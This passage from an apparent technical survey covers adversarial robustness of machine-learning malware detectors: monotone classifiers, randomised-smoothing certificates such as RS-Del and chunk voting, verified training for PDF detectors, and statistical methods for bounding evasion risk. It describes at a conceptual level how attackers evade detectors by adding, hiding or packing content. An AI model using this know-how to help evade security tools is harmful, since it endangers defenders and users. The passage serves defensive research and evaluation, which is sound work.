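MalSets, the paper's own design, turns each feature separately into 200 numbers, then keeps the largest value in each of the 200 positions. Adding a feature can raise these maximums but never lower them, so only the final step, a weighted sum, needs non-negative weights to prevent added content from lowering the malware score. The earlier steps can use negative weights, which may explain why MalSets loses less than the neural network does.

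MalSets can also use features that were absent from its training data. A detector with a fixed feature list ignores any string not on the list, and 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never appeared in the training year. MalSets uses a language model to turn the text of each string into numbers, so it can evaluate a new string by its similarity to known ones.

Without an attack, the monotone version of MalSets has an F1 score of 38.4%, which is slightly higher than the ordinary neural network's but lower than ordinary MalSets' 48.1%. The white-box attack cut ordinary MalSets' score to 2.3% but did not change the monotone version's.

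Herzog and colleagues' results also suggest that extra features can help the defender. If a benign app has every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must give it at least as high a score, so it can't catch the malware without also flagging the benign app. With 10,000 features, 32% of the malware overlapped with a benign app in this way, compared with 14% with 100,000 features and 3% with every available string. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 features kept the guarantee against additions and raised the monotone trees' F1 score from 23.9% to 28.2%, though the linear detector's fell from 23.6% to 20.4%.

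### Robustness defined by reachable programs

Gimenez and colleagues define robustness in terms of changes to programs rather than features. Let $M$ be the set of changes an attacker can make to a program, which can include removals and replacements as well as additions. A program $P'$ is reachable from $P$ if the attacker can turn $P$ into $P'$ using any number of changes from $M$. A detector is robust if, whenever it flags $P$, it also flags every program reachable from $P$.

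A monotone detector is robust in this sense if no change in $M$ lowers a feature. Gimenez and colleagues also argue the converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one working on reprocessed features. The simplest such reprocessing reduces all the features to one, the robust detector's verdict, with 1 for malware and 0 for benign. The attacker can't change this feature from 1 to 0, because the detector is robust. A second detector that flags a program whenever the feature is 1 is monotone and gives the same verdicts as the first.

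The proof orders programs by score, but its definition of a robust detector allows the score to fall as long as it stays above the threshold. Ordering programs by verdict instead closes this gap in the proof.

The result implies that a detector can be made monotone without losing accuracy if it uses the right features. It doesn't help find a robust detector, since the reprocessing has to start with one. The difficulty is finding features that attackers can't lower and that still separate malware from benign software.

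With 40 hand-picked Windows features, ordinary gradient-boosted decision trees ranked a malicious program above a benign one 92.3% of the time and still caught 99.0% of the malware after eight attacks. Monotone trees, which provably cannot be evaded by adding content, caught 100%, but their ranking accuracy was only 76.2%, where guessing would give 50%. They gave up 16 points of ranking accuracy for one point of measured robustness, though the proof might still be worth having against stronger attacks.

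### ERDALT and changes it has not seen

Gimenez and colleagues' other detector, ERDALT, learns the reprocessing from examples of attacks. For example, an attacker might be able to replace a call to one file-opening function with a call to an equivalent one, which lowers the first function's count by 1 and raises the second's by 1. If the attacker can also make the reverse swap, they can lower either count, so a monotone detector can't safely rely on either one alone. It can rely on their sum, because the swaps don't change it.

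ERDALT looks for such combinations automatically. Its first layer, $L$, computes weighted sums of the features, and the remaining layers are monotone. Training pushes $L$ towards weights for which $L(\delta)$ has no negative entry, where $\delta$ is the change in the feature vector caused by any known attack step. If it succeeds, an attack made up of known steps $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k$ gives

$$L(x+\delta_1+\dots+\delta_k)=L(x)+L(\delta_1)+\dots+L(\delta_k)\ge L(x),$$

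so the malware score can't fall.

The proof assumes that training included every possible $\delta$. If the attacker finds a third file-opening function that was missing from the examples, replacing the first function with the third lowers the learned sum by 1, which may lower the score. ERDALT therefore shares a weakness with adversarial training, which gave REPLICANT's targets little protection once the attacker had enough new code. The proof also requires a finite list of possible $\delta$, which does not suit histograms, because the effect of added content on a histogram depends on what the file already contains.

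In tests using EMBER features and 1,033 adversarial training examples, ERDALT caught 96.0% of the malware after the eight attacks, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary neural network. Adversarially trained decision trees caught about 95% and ranked programs more accurately than ERDALT (97.6% against 93.0%). A simpler method discarded every feature that any of the training attacks had lowered, then trained monotone trees on the rest. None of the eight attacks evaded those trees, but their ranking accuracy was 86.7%.

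### Changes outside the proof

If the attacker in the three-feature example hides the call that sends text messages, the score falls from 1.9 to 0.8 and the app passes. Berger and colleagues attacked Drebin by hiding permission requests and function calls. Herzog and colleagues accept that removing and obfuscating features is feasible, but leave both out of their threat model, so their proof doesn't apply to an attacker who can do either.

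Packing can hide many features at once. Fleshman and colleagues exclude it and suggest running packed programs to observe what they do. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotone detectors to logs of a program's behaviour. Each new line in the log can only raise the malware score, so harmless activity can't cancel out something malicious that the program has already done. But malware can check whether someone is monitoring it and avoid doing anything malicious that the log would record.

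Access to source code weakens the premise further. For example, a malware author with the source can rewrite the program to import fewer functions, which lowers the value of one of Gimenez and colleagues' 40 features.

Monotone detectors still need retraining. Incer and colleagues' detector from March 2013 caught 57% of the malware that appeared immediately afterwards but only 44% in June 2014, while its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. But retraining may let an attacker corrupt the detector by slipping altered samples into the training data, and neither Incer and colleagues nor Herzog and colleagues claim to protect against this.

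Incer and colleagues present their detector as a way to make evasion harder, not as a perfect defence. It fully protects against attackers who can only add content. Other attackers have to remove or disguise something the malware uses, so the protection against them depends on how difficult that is. Smoothing, which classifies a file using many altered copies of it, can also provide guarantees against removals, but only up to a limited number of edits.

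## Certificates that hold up to a limited number of edits

A guarantee's certified radius is the largest change it covers. No attack within that radius can alter the detector's verdict, whatever the attacker knows.

### Voting on what is left of a file

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) applied it to MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes. The detector, also called RS-Del, makes a copy by deleting each byte with the same probability $p$ and closing the gaps. It flags the file if MalConv classifies at least half of the copies as malicious.

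With $p=0.995$, a copy of a 250,000-byte file keeps only about 1,250 bytes, so Huang and colleagues train MalConv on such shortened copies. A vote based on one copy is less reliable than a classification of the whole file, but 1,000 copies together contain more than 99% of the file's bytes, and signs of malware often occur in several places.

### Deriving the radius

Let $\mu$ be the probability that MalConv classifies a random copy of the original file as malicious. Suppose an attacker overwrites $r$ bytes, and we apply the same random deletions to the original and altered files. With probability $p^r$, the deletions remove all $r$ overwritten positions, so the two copies are identical and get the same verdict.

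The verdicts can differ only in the other $1-p^r$ of cases. Even if all of those changed from malicious to benign, the new vote share $\mu'$ would satisfy

$$\mu'\ge\mu-(1-p^r).$$

The detector still flags the file if the right-hand side is at least the voting threshold $t$, which is true whenever

$$r\le\frac{\ln(1+t-\mu)}{\ln p}.$$

With $p=0.995$, $\mu=0.99$ and $t=0.5$, the limit is 134.3, so the certified radius is 134 bytes. After 134 substitutions, the vote share is still at least 50.1%. At 135, the bound drops to 49.8% and the guarantee no longer holds, although possibly no attack succeeds with 135 substitutions.

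Huang and colleagues prove the same formula for any mixture of substitutions, insertions and deletions, and show that substitutions are the worst case. Their proof is harder because the two files can differ in length. To handle this, they match up copies using the longest sequence of bytes that both files contain in the same order.

Each edit is slightly less effective for an attacker who can only insert bytes. The random deletions remove all $r$ inserted bytes with probability $p^r$, so the vote share is at least $p^r\mu$. The radius in the example is 136, compared with 780 for an attacker who can only delete. The paper's table of formulas counts edits from the altered file back to the original, so its row for insertions applies to an attacker who deletes. A reader who missed this would greatly overestimate the protection against added content.

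### Estimating the vote share

A 250,000-byte file has $2^{250{,}000}$ possible deletion patterns, so nobody can calculate $\mu$ exactly. Huang and colleagues classify 4,000 copies with random deletions and use a lower bound on $\mu$ that is correct with 95% confidence. If 3,960 of the 4,000 votes (99%) are for "malicious", the bound is about 0.987 and the radius falls from 134 bytes to 133. With 99 votes out of 100, the radius would fall to 120 bytes.

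Even if all 4,000 votes agree, the radius is 137 bytes, one less than the formula's maximum of 138 for this deletion rate. For each file, the bound also has up to a 5% chance of being too high. Raising the confidence to 99.9% would reduce that chance to at most 0.1%, and a unanimous file would still get 137 bytes.

The certificate also applies to the exact vote share, which the working detector only estimates by taking a new vote with 1,000 random copies each time. If an attack at the edge of the radius pushed the true share down to 50.1%, a single vote could give the wrong result almost half the time. An attacker could then resubmit the file until it passed, as with other randomised defences. To make each vote reliable, the defender has to require a wider margin, which reduces the radius.

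### What RS-Del certifies

The table shows results on 13,904 test files from Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs, with the false positive rate set to 0.5%.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median radius | Median share of file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | none | none |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 0.009% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.026% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.056% |
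| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.227% |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the detector has a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes, which means it classifies 91% of the files correctly and provably keeps doing so after any 128 edits. Checking every possible set of edits would take more than $10^{308}$ classifications per file.

Accuracy fell more on VTFeed, a larger collection from VirusTotal, where a deletion rate of 99% cut it from 98.9% to 86.9% and gave a median radius of 68 bytes. Huang and colleagues' unoptimised code took 500 hours to certify the VTFeed test files at a 97% deletion rate, or about 65 seconds per file.

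Lowering the voting threshold increases the radius for malware and reduces it for benign files, which attackers have little reason to alter. When 5% of the votes were enough to flag a file, the median radius rose to 578 bytes for malware and fell to 10 for benign files. The error rates barely changed, because Huang and colleagues also adjusted MalConv's own threshold to keep false positives at 0.5%.

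RS-Del can also delete whole machine instructions instead of single bytes. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, its accuracy was 96.8% and its median certified radius was 137 pieces, many of them several bytes long.

### Voting by chunk

RS-Del gives the same guarantee whether 128 edits are scattered or consecutive. Many attacks on Windows programs put their changes in a few contiguous blocks, such as a new section or bytes appended to the end of the file, and a defence designed for blocks can certify robustness to changes in far more bytes.

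*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides a file into pieces, runs MalConv on each piece separately and takes a majority vote. An attacker who changes one block of bytes can affect only the pieces that block touches. Huang and colleagues object that few evasion studies assume such an attacker, that many published attacks break the assumption, and that DRSM has to pad or trim files to a fixed length.

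Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, extended the approach to inserted content. They cut each file into chunks of $z$ bytes. A block of $s$ overwritten bytes touches at most

$$\Delta=\left\lceil\frac{s}{z}\right\rceil+1$$

chunks. Each chunk that switches from malicious to benign narrows the malicious side's lead by two votes, so the verdict is safe if the lead is at least $2\Delta$. Inserted chunks add benign votes without taking any malicious ones away, so a lead of $\Delta$ is enough. The detector counts every chunk, so the certificate has no sampling error.

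If a malicious file of 51,200 bytes is cut into 100 chunks of 512 bytes, and 90 chunks are classified as malicious and 10 as benign, the 80-vote lead certifies the file against overwriting any single block of up to 19,968 bytes or inserting one of up to 40,448. But an attacker who changes one byte in each of 41 malicious chunks might turn the vote to 51–49 for "benign". RS-Del can certify more than three times as many scattered edits.

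Insertions also shift everything after them, which changes the contents of later chunks. Gibert and colleagues address this by padding each header and section to a whole number of chunks before the vote. Without this padding, bytes added at the end could alter the last existing chunk as well as create new ones, and the required lead would be one vote too small.

Adding a section to a program also requires editing its header. That edit overwrites existing bytes, which the insertion theorem doesn't cover, so a full certificate would have to count it as a separate overwritten block.

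The next table gives certified accuracy for MalConv with 512-byte chunks, on files of up to 1 megabyte. Accuracy on unaltered files was 96.1%, compared with 97.0% for ordinary MalConv.

| Size of change, as a share of the file | Overwritten block | Inserted block |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

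Insertions as large as the file defeat the guarantee because the new chunks can outvote the old ones. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report that detection dropped sharply when they inserted that much benign code. A detector that flagged any file with at least a fixed number of malicious chunks would avoid this problem because insertions cannot lower the count, but it would probably raise more false alarms on large benign files.

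Gibert and colleagues also attacked 500 malicious files with a combination of several kinds of insertion. Ordinary MalConv caught 33.0% of the altered files, an RS-Del version 66.0% and the chunk-based version 85.2%. The comparison may be unfair to RS-Del, because Gibert and colleagues report deleting 3% of bytes, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted 97% when they tested attacks. At 3%, a single edited byte survives in nearly every copy, so the formula certifies no edits.

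### A formula without a matching proof

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, claim a certificate for detectors that use EMBER's 2,381 features. Their detector votes on 50 altered copies of a feature vector. To make a copy, they divide the features into groups of about 50, set 20% of the groups to zero, and add random noise to a tenth of the remaining features. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma=0.3$. They then calculate a lower bound $p_{\text{low}}$ on the vote share and a radius

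$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{low}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations.

This formula comes from work on images, and its proof assumes that every feature receives noise. Giri and colleagues give no proof for their scheme, in which a given feature receives noise in only 8% of copies and stays unchanged in 72%.

The formula can fail even for a simple decision tree. Suppose the tree labels a file benign if one feature is at least 2.5 but below 5, and malicious otherwise. If a file's value is exactly 5, the tree labels it malicious in the 72% of copies where the feature is unchanged, the 20% where it is zero, and about half of the noisy ones, or about 96% in total. With 48 of 50 votes for "malicious", the formula gives a radius of about 0.23. But lowering the feature to 4.99 changes the label of all the unchanged copies, which leaves about 24% of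 the votes for "malicious".

Even a valid radius of this size might be too small to be useful. With 50 votes, the radius can be at most about 0.3, and EMBER's features include the file's size in bytes. Unless the engineers rescale that feature, adding one byte moves the vector by at least 1, which is outside the radius.

Giri and colleagues base their claim of robustness to rewritten malware on tests. They rewrote malicious programs with PyMetaEngine, which changes a program's instructions while preserving what it does. The undefended detector still caught 99.80% of them and the smoothed one 99.86%, so there were almost no evasions for the defence to prevent. A clear difference appeared only after they also added random noise to the feature vectors. With noise in 40% of the groups, the undefended detector caught 84.1% and the smoothed one 99.6%. This is good evidence of resistance to random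 noise, but an attacker would choose the most harmful changes rather than random ones.

### Verified training for PDF malware

Unlike smoothing, which needs only the network's classifications, verified training uses the network's weights to calculate how low the malware score could go under any allowed change. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* applies verified training to PDF files, which are structured as trees with branches for things like pages and metadata. Chen and colleagues represent each file by 3,514 features that record which paths exist in its tree.

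"On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers" counts an attacker's changes in subtrees, the branches directly under the root of a PDF's tree structure. Its data contain 42 of them. An attacker allowed to insert content in one subtree can add anything there. The subtree for pages has 1,195 features, so this one change allows $2^{1{,}195}$ combinations.

The verification replaces each feature that the attacker can change with the range from 0 to 1, then computes the resulting range of scores. Suppose a linear detector scores a file at 3.0 and has a threshold of 2.5, and one subtree has three absent features with weights of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3. Whatever the attacker inserts there, the score stays between 2.6 and 3.2, which is above the threshold, so the file is certified against insertions in that subtree.

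The calculation passes the ranges through a neural network one layer at a time. The final range contains every reachable score but may be wider than necessary, so a file can fail verification even though no attack on it exists. Training adds the loss at the worst end of this range to the ordinary loss. The added term is an upper limit on the worst-case loss, which adversarial training does not provide.

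The table gives the share of test malware for which the analysis proved that no attack of each kind could succeed.

| Detector | False positives | Deletion in one subtree | Insertion in one subtree | Insertion anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained on one-subtree changes | 0.15% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Verified training on one-subtree changes | 0.56% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 0% |
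| Verified training on these and insertion anywhere | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Monotone decision trees | 1.78% | 7.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The adversarially trained network looked much safer under attack. It caught 84.6% of the malware when a gradient attack could insert content in one subtree, but the analysis could certify none of it. The true worst case lies somewhere between those figures. The attack certainly missed some evasions, because the network caught 94.7% when the same attack could insert content anywhere. That attack could still use every one-subtree insertion, so a competent search would have evaded detection at least as often as before.

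### Attacks larger than the radius

The main objection to these certificates is that malware authors can change far more bytes than the certificates cover. Gibert and colleagues say that a radius of 128 bytes is too small because leading attacks usually change thousands. Huang and colleagues measured how many bytes five published attacks change. The medians were 17 and 58 bytes for two attacks that edit file headers, about 17,000 for displacement, 35,000 for one that fills unused space, and 2.1 million for GAMMA, which adds sections from benign programs.

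RS-Del can certify many files against the two header attacks, but those attacks evaded even the undefended MalConv less than 1% of the time. The certificate would also cover a more effective attack of the same size. Raising the deletion rate can't extend the certificate to displacement attacks, because certifying 17,000 edits with a threshold of one half would leave about 10 bytes of a 250,000-byte file, which is too little to classify.

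The usual reply is that a certificate can make attacks harder even beyond its radius, and the PDF study supports this. Chen and colleagues used an evolutionary attack that could make any changes that kept the file malicious. It eventually evaded every network that lacked protection against insertions at arbitrary positions, but evading all the test files took up to 133 feature changes against the ordinary network, 252 against the adversarially trained one and 475 against the one with verified training on one-subtree changes.

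Other attacks targeted particular defences. One moved the malicious code to a different part of the file and needed at most 10 feature changes to evade the monotone trees on every file. Another spread its changes over many subtrees to evade the network with one-subtree protection, and needed at least 263 feature changes. The network with both kinds of verified training still caught 44% of the malware after three weeks of attack.

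This extra protection depends on the attack, however. Attacks that inserted malicious code into a benign PDF evaded the network with one-subtree protection every time, because the guarantees covered only changes to files that were already malicious.

RS-Del has mixed results against attacks that make more edits than its certified radius covers. The table shows attack success rates at a deletion rate of 97%, where the median certified radius is 22 bytes.

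| Attack | Sleipnir2, ordinary | Sleipnir2, RS-Del | VTFeed, ordinary | VTFeed, RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Filling unused space | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| GAMMA | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

Smoothing made evasion easier in two of the six combinations of attack and dataset. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two largest attacks add so much content that it obscures the signs of malware. Defenders therefore have to test a smoothed detector outside its certified radius, as they would any other detector.

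### Whether certificates shrink in high dimension

For some ways of measuring change, smoothing certificates do get weaker as features are added. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied smoothing that adds independent random noise to every feature. They measured change with the $\ell_p$ norms, a family of distances in which a higher $p$ gives more weight to the largest single change. (This $p$ has nothing to do with the deletion probability.) For $p>2$, they proved that the largest certifiable radius shrinks with the number of features $d$ at least as fast as

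$$\frac{1}{d^{\frac12-\frac1p}}.$$

In the extreme case, the attacker may change all $d$ features, but each only by a limited amount. The certified radius then shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. If the attacker shifts every feature by the same amount in the same direction, the sum of the features moves in proportion to $d$. The random noise partly cancels out in the sum, so its effect grows only as $\sqrt d$. Going from 100 features to 10,000 therefore cuts the certifiable change per feature by a factor of ten.

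For straight-line distance ($p=2$), their bound doesn't depend on $d$, so the result does not carry over. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a later bound for this distance with a factor of $1/\sqrt d$. But that factor multiplies the typical length of the noise vector, which grows as $\sqrt d$ if each feature gets a fixed amount of noise. The bound therefore shrinks as features are added only if the total noise is held constant.

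None of these theorems applies to RS-Del, which deletes bytes instead of adding noise and counts edits instead of measuring their size. Its formula doesn't include the file's length, so a longer file with the same vote share gets the same number of certified edits. But a radius of 137 bytes is a smaller fraction of a longer file, which matters against attacks that make more edits to longer files.

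Longer files might allow larger certificates. If MalConv needs about 1,250 bytes for a useful vote, the detector can delete 99.5% of a 250,000-byte file and 99.94% of a 2-million-byte one, which would raise the maximum radius from 138 bytes to about 1,100. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, developed a method that varies the deletion rate with input length, along with a new proof that covers such rates. The method gave much larger certificates on four language tasks, but they did not test it on malware.

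## How to measure the risk that remains

A good evaluation narrows the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the share of malware that a detector would still catch under attack. Certificates provide the lower bound, and attack tests provide the upper bound because every altered program that gets through is a proven failure.

### What the figure refers to

A figure for residual risk applies to one threat model, one population of malware and one false positive rate. Let $R(z)$ again be the set of working programs that an attacker can make from a malicious program $z$, this time including $z$ itself. Let $D$ be the population of malware, and let $t$ be the threshold that gives the chosen false positive rate. The true robust accuracy is

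$$A=\Pr_{z\sim D}\big[f(\varphi(z'))>t\ \text{ for every } z'\in R(z)\big],$$

and the worst-case residual risk is $1-A$. In the examples below, $D$ contains only malware that the detector catches before anyone alters it, so $1-A$ is the success rate of a perfect attacker, one who finds every evasion that exists. Real attackers find fewer, especially if they can submit only a handful of programs.

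### The two-sided bound

Nobody can compute $A$ directly for a large detector, but two things that testers can measure lie on either side of it:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;A\;\le\;\text{accuracy under the strongest attack tried}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a certified program has no evasive variant. The right-hand inequality holds because every program that evaded the detector in testing has an evasive variant, and programs detected in every test may also have one that nobody found.

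Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 malicious programs that the detector catches. For 420 of them, a proof shows that no change the threat model allows can evade detection. The detector still catches 880 under every attack tried, so the true robust accuracy on these programs is between 42% and 88%. The tester then tries a new kind of change that the threat model already allowed, such as editing a part of the file that the earlier attacks left alone. The detector now catches only 610 under every attack, so the upper bound falls to 61%.

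| | Certified | Unknown | Evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacks | 420 | 460 | 120 |
| With the new kind of change | 420 | 190 | 390 |

The tester now knows more about the detector, which is no weaker than before. The midpoint of the original range, 65%, would have been a bad estimate because it is above the new maximum. If the new change had been outside the threat model, the certificates would not have covered it, and the lower end of the range would have dropped to zero until someone proved new certificates.

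Published results often don't meet the conditions for the two inequalities. A certificate for 128 edited bytes gives no lower bound under a threat model that lets the attacker add 1% to a file's size. An attack on feature vectors gives a valid upper bound only if working programs have those vectors. Most adversarially trained detectors have no certificate, so their lower bound is zero.

### An order for the tests

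A tester can get a credible upper end by working in this order:

1. Set the threshold using benign programs.
2. List every change the attacker may make.
3. Run several adaptive attacks, and count a program as lost if any of them succeeds.
4. Plot the success rate against the budget, up to no limit.
5. Withhold some kinds of change from training, then attack with them.
6. Repeat the tests on malware that appeared later.

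The tester sets the threshold before the attack because it determines which altered programs evade detection. For this reason, Li and colleagues ran MalGuise separately at each of three false positive rates. A tester who moves the threshold after seeing the attack results can make almost any detector look robust, but the detector will then raise more false alarms. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) recommends that researchers plot accuracy and robustness together. It also warns that results from different papers routinely can't be compared, because their assumptions and methods differ.

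If testers list the changes an attacker may make before running the attacks, they can't later dismiss an inconvenient evasion as unrealistic. They should record whether the attacker can hide features as well as add them, what the attacker knows, and how many submissions the attacker can make.

### Why one attack isn't enough

Different attacks can have very different success rates against the same detector. Herzog and colleagues ran five attacks on a neural network that used Drebin features and was retrained monthly, and the average success rates were 30.2%, 49.5%, 76.8%, 99.4% and 100%. The lowest rate came from a guided search that used the detector's responses. Adding randomly chosen pieces of code that were known to change the features averaged 76.8%. A tester who had used only the guided search would have thought the network fairly safe.

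The success rate of the best attack on such a list can understate the risk. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends combining the attacks sample by sample, so that a program counts as evading the detector if any attack succeeds with it. If 100 attacks each succeed with a different 1% of the programs, the best single attack has a success rate of 1%, but together they succeed with every program. The combined rate is the one that applies to an attacker who can try several methods. Even that rate is only a minimum for the true error rate, since an untried attack might succeed where these fail.

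It's also hard to know in advance which attacks to include. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues recombined the components of well-known attacks into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They tested these on seven datasets and found that the attacks' ranking depended heavily on the data, the threat model and whether the model had been adversarially trained. A standard set of attacks chosen for image classifiers may therefore be a poor test of malware detectors.

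Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, treat the choice of attacks as a problem of allocating a limited number of queries. They run a large pool of attacks on image classifiers and record the smallest successful change that any attack finds for each image. They then look for a subset of attacks that comes close to these results with fewer queries. They give some attacks only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because running them longer rarely improves their results. The method compares the subset only with the full pool, so it can't measure how far the full pool falls short of the true worst case.

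### The whole budget curve

Let $d(z)$ be the smallest number of changes with which any of the attacks got program $z$ past the detector, or infinity if none succeeded. For $n$ test programs, the robust accuracy at a budget of $k$ is

$$\rho(k)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{z: d(z)>k\}.$$

Plotting $\rho(k)$ shows how quickly protection fails as the budget grows. Comparing two detectors at a single budget can mislead because their curves may cross, as those of AT-MaxMA and PAD-SMA did under σ-binary. Such crossings are common among image defences. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget for straight-line distance on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

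*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises extending the curve until the attack always succeeds. An attack that can only add features to malware may never reach that point, even with no limit on how many it adds, so the tester should also run it on an undefended detector that uses the same features. If the attack fails there too, the problem is probably in the attack. If it succeeds, it still may not be strong enough to test the hardened detector.

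The paper also suggests the median distance as a single summary number. If fewer than half the programs evade the detector, the median is infinite, so the tester can instead report the distance at which 10% have evaded it.

### Withheld changes and later malware

A detector's results against familiar changes are a poor guide to how it will handle new ones, as REPLICANT's gains from unfamiliar code showed. According to *NIST*, any defence has to work against unforeseen attacks, so its designers should try to break it themselves.

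The tester should withhold whole kinds of change from training, such as all the code taken from one type of app, because the test is too easy if each withheld piece has a near copy in the training set. Repeating the experiment with a different kind withheld each time shows how much the result depends on which kind is withheld. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports the worst case separately for attacks seen in training, unseen attacks and all attacks together, which makes it easy to see where a defence fails. No such test can include a change that nobody has thought of, so a good result on withheld changes may still overstate the detector's robustness.

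When a detector is tested on later malware, averaging its monthly evasion rates can mislead if it catches few malicious apps in some months. Suppose it catches 200 malicious apps in one month and 20 of them evade it after an attack, but the next month it catches only two and both evade it after an attack. The average of the monthly rates is 55%, but pooling the two months gives 22 evasions out of 202 apps, or 10.9%. Herzog and colleagues pooled the months for some of their tests because several detectors caught only a handful of malicious apps in a month.

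Those tests also included altered apps in the data used for monthly retraining, as would happen in practice. In one version, the attacker kept altering each app until the detector classified it as benign with enough confidence that analysts would probably not be asked to check it. Such an attack can prevent retraining from correcting the detector's mistakes, an effect that a test on a fixed detector can't reveal.

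### What zero successes in 1,000 trials means

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each program, the chance that it fails on all of 1,000 independent programs is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003.$$

If an attack fails in all of 1,000 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 0.3%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. For $n$ trials without a success, the limit is roughly $3/n$. The limit applies only to the attack tested and the population that the programs came from, so a different attack might still succeed every time.

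The calculation also assumes that the programs are independent, but malware comes in families. In EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 families, 12 of which account for 34% of the malicious files. If a test set of 1,000 programs comes from 50 families, and all members of a family respond to the attack in the same way, the test has only 50 independent trials. The limit is then 5.8% instead of 0.3%.

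Small test sets can make a defence look much better than the evidence supports. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) took random forests that used EMBER features and hardened them against an automated attack on Windows programs. The table shows the share of malware that evaded detection, with the average number of queries per successful evasion in brackets.

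| Malware family | No adversarial training | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% (16) | 6.3% (932) | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% (31) | 45.3% (80) | 1.9% (3,118) |
| DCRat | 96.0% (16) | 90.0% (60) | 0% |

The benefit of repeated rounds is far too large to be chance, particularly for DCRat, where a single round did almost nothing. The researchers describe the result as near-total immunity, but the percentages imply test sets of only 48, 53 and 50 malicious programs. With 95% confidence, the true evasion rates could be as high as about 6% for Mokes and DCRat and 9% for Strab. The final attack was also the one used in training, so the figures don't measure how the detectors would fare against a different attack.

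Measuring the false positive rate requires even larger samples. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester must run the detector on about 3,000 benign programs without a single false alarm.

However, sampling error is often the smaller problem. In the example with 1,000 programs, it adds about 3 percentage points of uncertainty to the lower end of the original range and 2 to the upper end, while the new kind of change moved the upper end by 27 points. Testing 100,000 programs with the original attacks would have given a precise answer that was still far too high.

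### Many attempts by one attacker

A low success rate per variant can still be dangerous if an attacker makes many variants. If each has a 2% chance of evading detection, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%.$$

The assumption of independence is doubtful because the variants share most of their features and usually face the same detector. An average evasion rate of 2% could mean that 2% of malicious programs evade detection with every variant and the rest never do. In that case, the chance that at least one of 100 variants evades detection is still 2%. The average would also be 2% if 10% of programs had a 20% chance per variant and the rest had none, but then about 10% of programs would evade detection within 100 attempts.

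If the chance of evasion per variant differs between programs but stays fixed for each one, assuming independence gives the highest possible estimate of the chance that at least one variant evades the detector. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed that estimate, because later variants are better. A defender who notices a series of similar files can lower the chance by blocking the sender or updating the detector. The safest approach is to measure it directly by making 100 variants of each test program and counting the programs with at least one success.

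### Time to evasion

Some defences slow an attack without stopping it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore adds a second curve, which plots accuracy against the number of steps the attack takes. A defence that fails after 100 steps is harder to break than one that fails after 10, even though accuracy eventually falls to zero with both.

The number of steps depends on the attack as much as on the detector. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) tested three attacks on PDFRATE, a detector of malicious PDF files, and all three eventually succeeded with each of 500 malicious files. Two were simple searches that tried an average of 1,048 random sequences of changes per file. The third, a better search, typically needed between 60 and 120. A time-to-evasion figure is therefore an upper limit on the work required, because a cleverer attacker may need less.

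Averages over successful attacks are also misleading because they leave out the attacks that failed. Suppose an attack gets 4 of 10 programs past a detector, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 queries, and the tester gives up on the other six after 1,000 queries each. The average for the successes is 25 queries, which makes the detector look weak even though it still caught most of the programs after 1,000. In Jurečková and colleagues' results for Strab, the average instead makes the detector look strong. They claim that attacks came to need about 100 times as many queries, but the figure behind that claim, 3,118 queries, appears to come from a single program.

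Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, handles such unfinished cases properly. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, applied it to attacks on image classifiers. The hazard $h(t)$ is the rate at which attacks succeed at time $t$ among samples that have survived until then. The share still surviving at time $t$ is

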